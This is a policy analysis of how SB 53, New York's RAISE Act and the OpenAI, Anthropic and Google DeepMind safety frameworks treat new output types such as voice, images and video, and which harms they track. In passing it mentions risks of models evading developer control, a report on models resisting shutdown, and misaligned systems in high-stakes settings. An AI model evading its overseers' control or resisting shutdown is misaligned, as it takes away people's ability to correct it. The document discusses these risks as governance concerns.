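Suppose a large developer has trained a text model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and later trains it to speak. If the developer's framework treats this as a substantial modification, the developer must publish a new report by the time it launches the speaking version. The report must list speech as an output type and summarise the relevant risk assessments.

If the framework doesn't treat a new output type as a substantial change, the developer doesn't have to publish a new report, and the old one can still list only text. An outdated list of outputs probably wouldn't violate SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements, which covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, and whether a large developer follows its framework.

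The developer could also connect the unchanged text model to a separate speech synthesiser. It would then have a good argument that it had not modified the frontier model, and training the synthesiser alone would be unlikely to take 10²⁶ operations.

Even a new report might not mention voice cloning. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

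Theft by false pretences is one of those crimes, so the definition could in principle cover fraud by a speaking model that works alone. It would not cover fraud in which a criminal directs the calls. Most frauds would also be too small to qualify, since the threshold is 40 times what Arup lost in the video-call fraud.

Sexual images fail the test for a different reason. Grok's users targeted far more than 50 people, but generating a picture at a user's request isn't one of the three kinds of conduct.

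Output type could matter to SB 53's exception for information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. If a model draws a clear diagram of a laboratory method that previously existed only in technical prose, its developer could argue that the facts were already public. A regulator could reply that the diagram is a different form and is easier for a novice to follow. The law contains no test for choosing between these readings.

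### New York's RAISE Act and the federal threat

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

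RAISE uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also requires developers to report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The law firm adds that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A business that added voice output to another developer's covered chatbot through its own app would therefore not have to report.

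New York has also copied California's gap. Developers must say in their frameworks when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. As in California, the report includes output types, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in administration. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. New York also requires developers to register, and opened a portal in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

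President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI rules than any other state. But an executive order can't override a state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft concerned laws on AI development (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)), which seem to include both SB 53 and RAISE. The states have gone ahead anyway. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states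 are forging* (2026) reported that they were regulating AI more six months after Trump's warning. New York opened its portal five months after the House draft.

### What makes a developer assess a model again

The wording of developers' frameworks matters because both states rely on them. Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises and later served as a foundation for SB 53, RAISE and the EU's rules, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it.

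OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and OpenAI promises to publish its findings under it with each frontier model release. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic also has a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. The table compares OpenAI's legal framework with Anthropic's voluntary policy and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

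| Possible trigger | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Capabilities "materially change through further post-training" | A public model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | "Meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the case for safety |
| Training computation | No | No | No |
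| Time | Considers an update every six months | Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed interval |
| Deployment | Use or integration materially increases risk | Some internal uses of more dangerous models | First outside release of a new frontier model |
| New output type | Implied at most | Implied at most | "Modality" is a factor |

OpenAI's full update test applies to models covered by the EU's AI Act. The company also says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have materially changed. OpenAI presents the framework as the document SB 53 requires, but the framework does not define when a model is "substantially modified". The provision for lighter tests comes closest, but those tests are optional.

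After each round of further training, Google DeepMind compares the new version of a model with the last one it fully assessed, using characteristics such as size, modality and benchmark scores. Its framework calls for another full assessment if the model has gained meaningful capabilities and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The framework doesn't specify whether "modality" means input, output or both.

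From October 2024, Anthropic reassessed models after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training computation with improvements in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated further training. The current policy has neither trigger. It requires regular reports on all publicly deployed models, with an extra analysis if a new one is significantly more capable. The policy doesn't mention output types, but Anthropic can still assess them, as it did in 2024 when it examined computer use under an earlier version.

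If Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each trained an existing text model to speak, they could respond in three different ways. Google DeepMind would have a clear reason to compare the new version with the old, then decide whether speech weakened its case that the model is safe. OpenAI would have to judge whether the change was material. Anthropic would probably not have to do an extra analysis, because adding speech doesn't necessarily make a model significantly more capable, but its next regular report would have to include the model. If Google DeepMind instead connected the model to a ready-made speech synthesiser, there would be no new training to prompt the comparison.

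Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do after an assessment. According to GovAI, its first policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now says it cannot commit unilaterally to all the safeguards it recommends for the industry, because less careful competitors might pull ahead. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

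### Tracked risks and the harms of speech, images and video

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's legal framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind's list is similar to the legal framework's, but has AI research and misalignment in place of loss of control.

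Anthropic's voluntary policy has thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research. Anthropic says its compliance framework adds cyberattacks and covers a wider range of weapons. The company's announcement doesn't mention manipulation.

| Harm | SB 53 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
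| Diagrams that help someone make a biological weapon | Yes, unless the information is already public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political manipulation with fake video | No | Exploratory | No | Exploratory, with limits |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Only if the model acts alone and losses are enormous | Much as in SB 53 | No | Possibly, if on a very large scale |
| Sexual images of real people | No | No | No | No |
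| Emotional dependence on a voice assistant | No | No | No | No |

The entries are based on one reading of each document's definitions, and a company could interpret its own more broadly. Still, voice fraud and sexual imagery, the harms that grew most when models gained speech and images, are at the edge of these frameworks or outside them, so improving the trigger for severe-risk tests would do little to reduce either. It would help most with illustrated instructions for making weapons, which all three companies already track.

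### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o's voice, persuasion was one of the four categories in its framework. The April 2025 revision removed that category. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk.

OpenAI's revised framework counts a capability as relevant only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Persuasion doesn't fit these criteria well. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4o's voice, the persuasive effect mostly faded within a week, and an effect that brief is hard to describe as severe or irreversible.

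OpenAI gave a more practical reason in its 2026 legal framework, arguing that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. The argument has some merit, because a campaign may use hundreds of accounts to post unremarkable messages, and a laboratory test of one conversation can't detect that.

Monitoring is a weak substitute for the ratings OpenAI gave up, which at least put GPT-4o's text and voice on one scale. OpenAI's monitoring also covers only its own services, while Sora's fakes reached their largest audiences elsewhere. A change of opinion that fades in a week can still have lasting effects if the person votes or sends money in the meantime.

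*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the revision more broadly. It mainly criticized the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks, but also objected that the framework includes almost nothing about the tests themselves, which readers have to look for in the system cards. This omission matters for output types too, because a company can keep to its list of tracked risks while testing only a model's text.

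In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. A company representative told Axios about new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

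In the method Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers first measure each participant's attitude, then randomly assign participants to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model not explicitly instructed to do so. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and check whether behaviour has changed. Adding a group that hears the model's replies instead of reading them would show how much the voice contributes to any change.

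Even so, Google's level would leave out much of the risk from images and video. It covers only changes "over the course of interactions with the model", and someone who sees a fake clip on social media has never interacted with the model that made it. OpenAI's definition is broader in this respect because it includes influence operations and election interference.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also closer on harmful manipulation than their headline positions are. OpenAI has put it back in its legal framework, almost certainly because the EU's Code requires signatories to consider it, and both companies call their approach exploratory. In practice, Google DeepMind has defined a capability level for manipulation and built tests for it, whereas OpenAI has set no tiers and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release.

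### Usage policies without a published trigger

Anthropic says that it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on catastrophic risks, and that its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. Google DeepMind likewise says that other company practices cover risks outside its framework. The developers don't claim that impersonation and sexual imagery are unimportant.

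This division has advantages. Severe-risk tests are slow and expensive, and they are valuable because they can catch a disaster before it happens. Misuse of pictures and voices is frequent enough for a company to study after launch, and filters can be corrected quickly. Usage policies can also cover products that frontier frameworks miss, such as an image generator trained with far less than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI ran thousands of tests on GPT-4o's images in 2025 even though its Preparedness Framework required no new evaluation.

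A usage policy lists what customers may not do, but it doesn't normally specify when the company must test its safeguards again. OpenAI published detailed test results when GPT-4o began to produce images, but included none in its safety note when it let Sora users animate photographs of other people. Nobody outside the company could say that the Sora decision broke a rule, because no published rule specified when testing was due.

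The two kinds of document also differ in legal force. If a large developer wrote into its SB 53 framework that every new output type is a substantial modification, existing law would require it to follow that rule and publish a report by the time it launches each one. The report would cover only catastrophic risks, so the developer would need a separate public commitment for voice cloning and sexual images, such as a promise to test the new output for those uses and publish the results before release. SB 53 would not require the developer to make that commitment or keep it.
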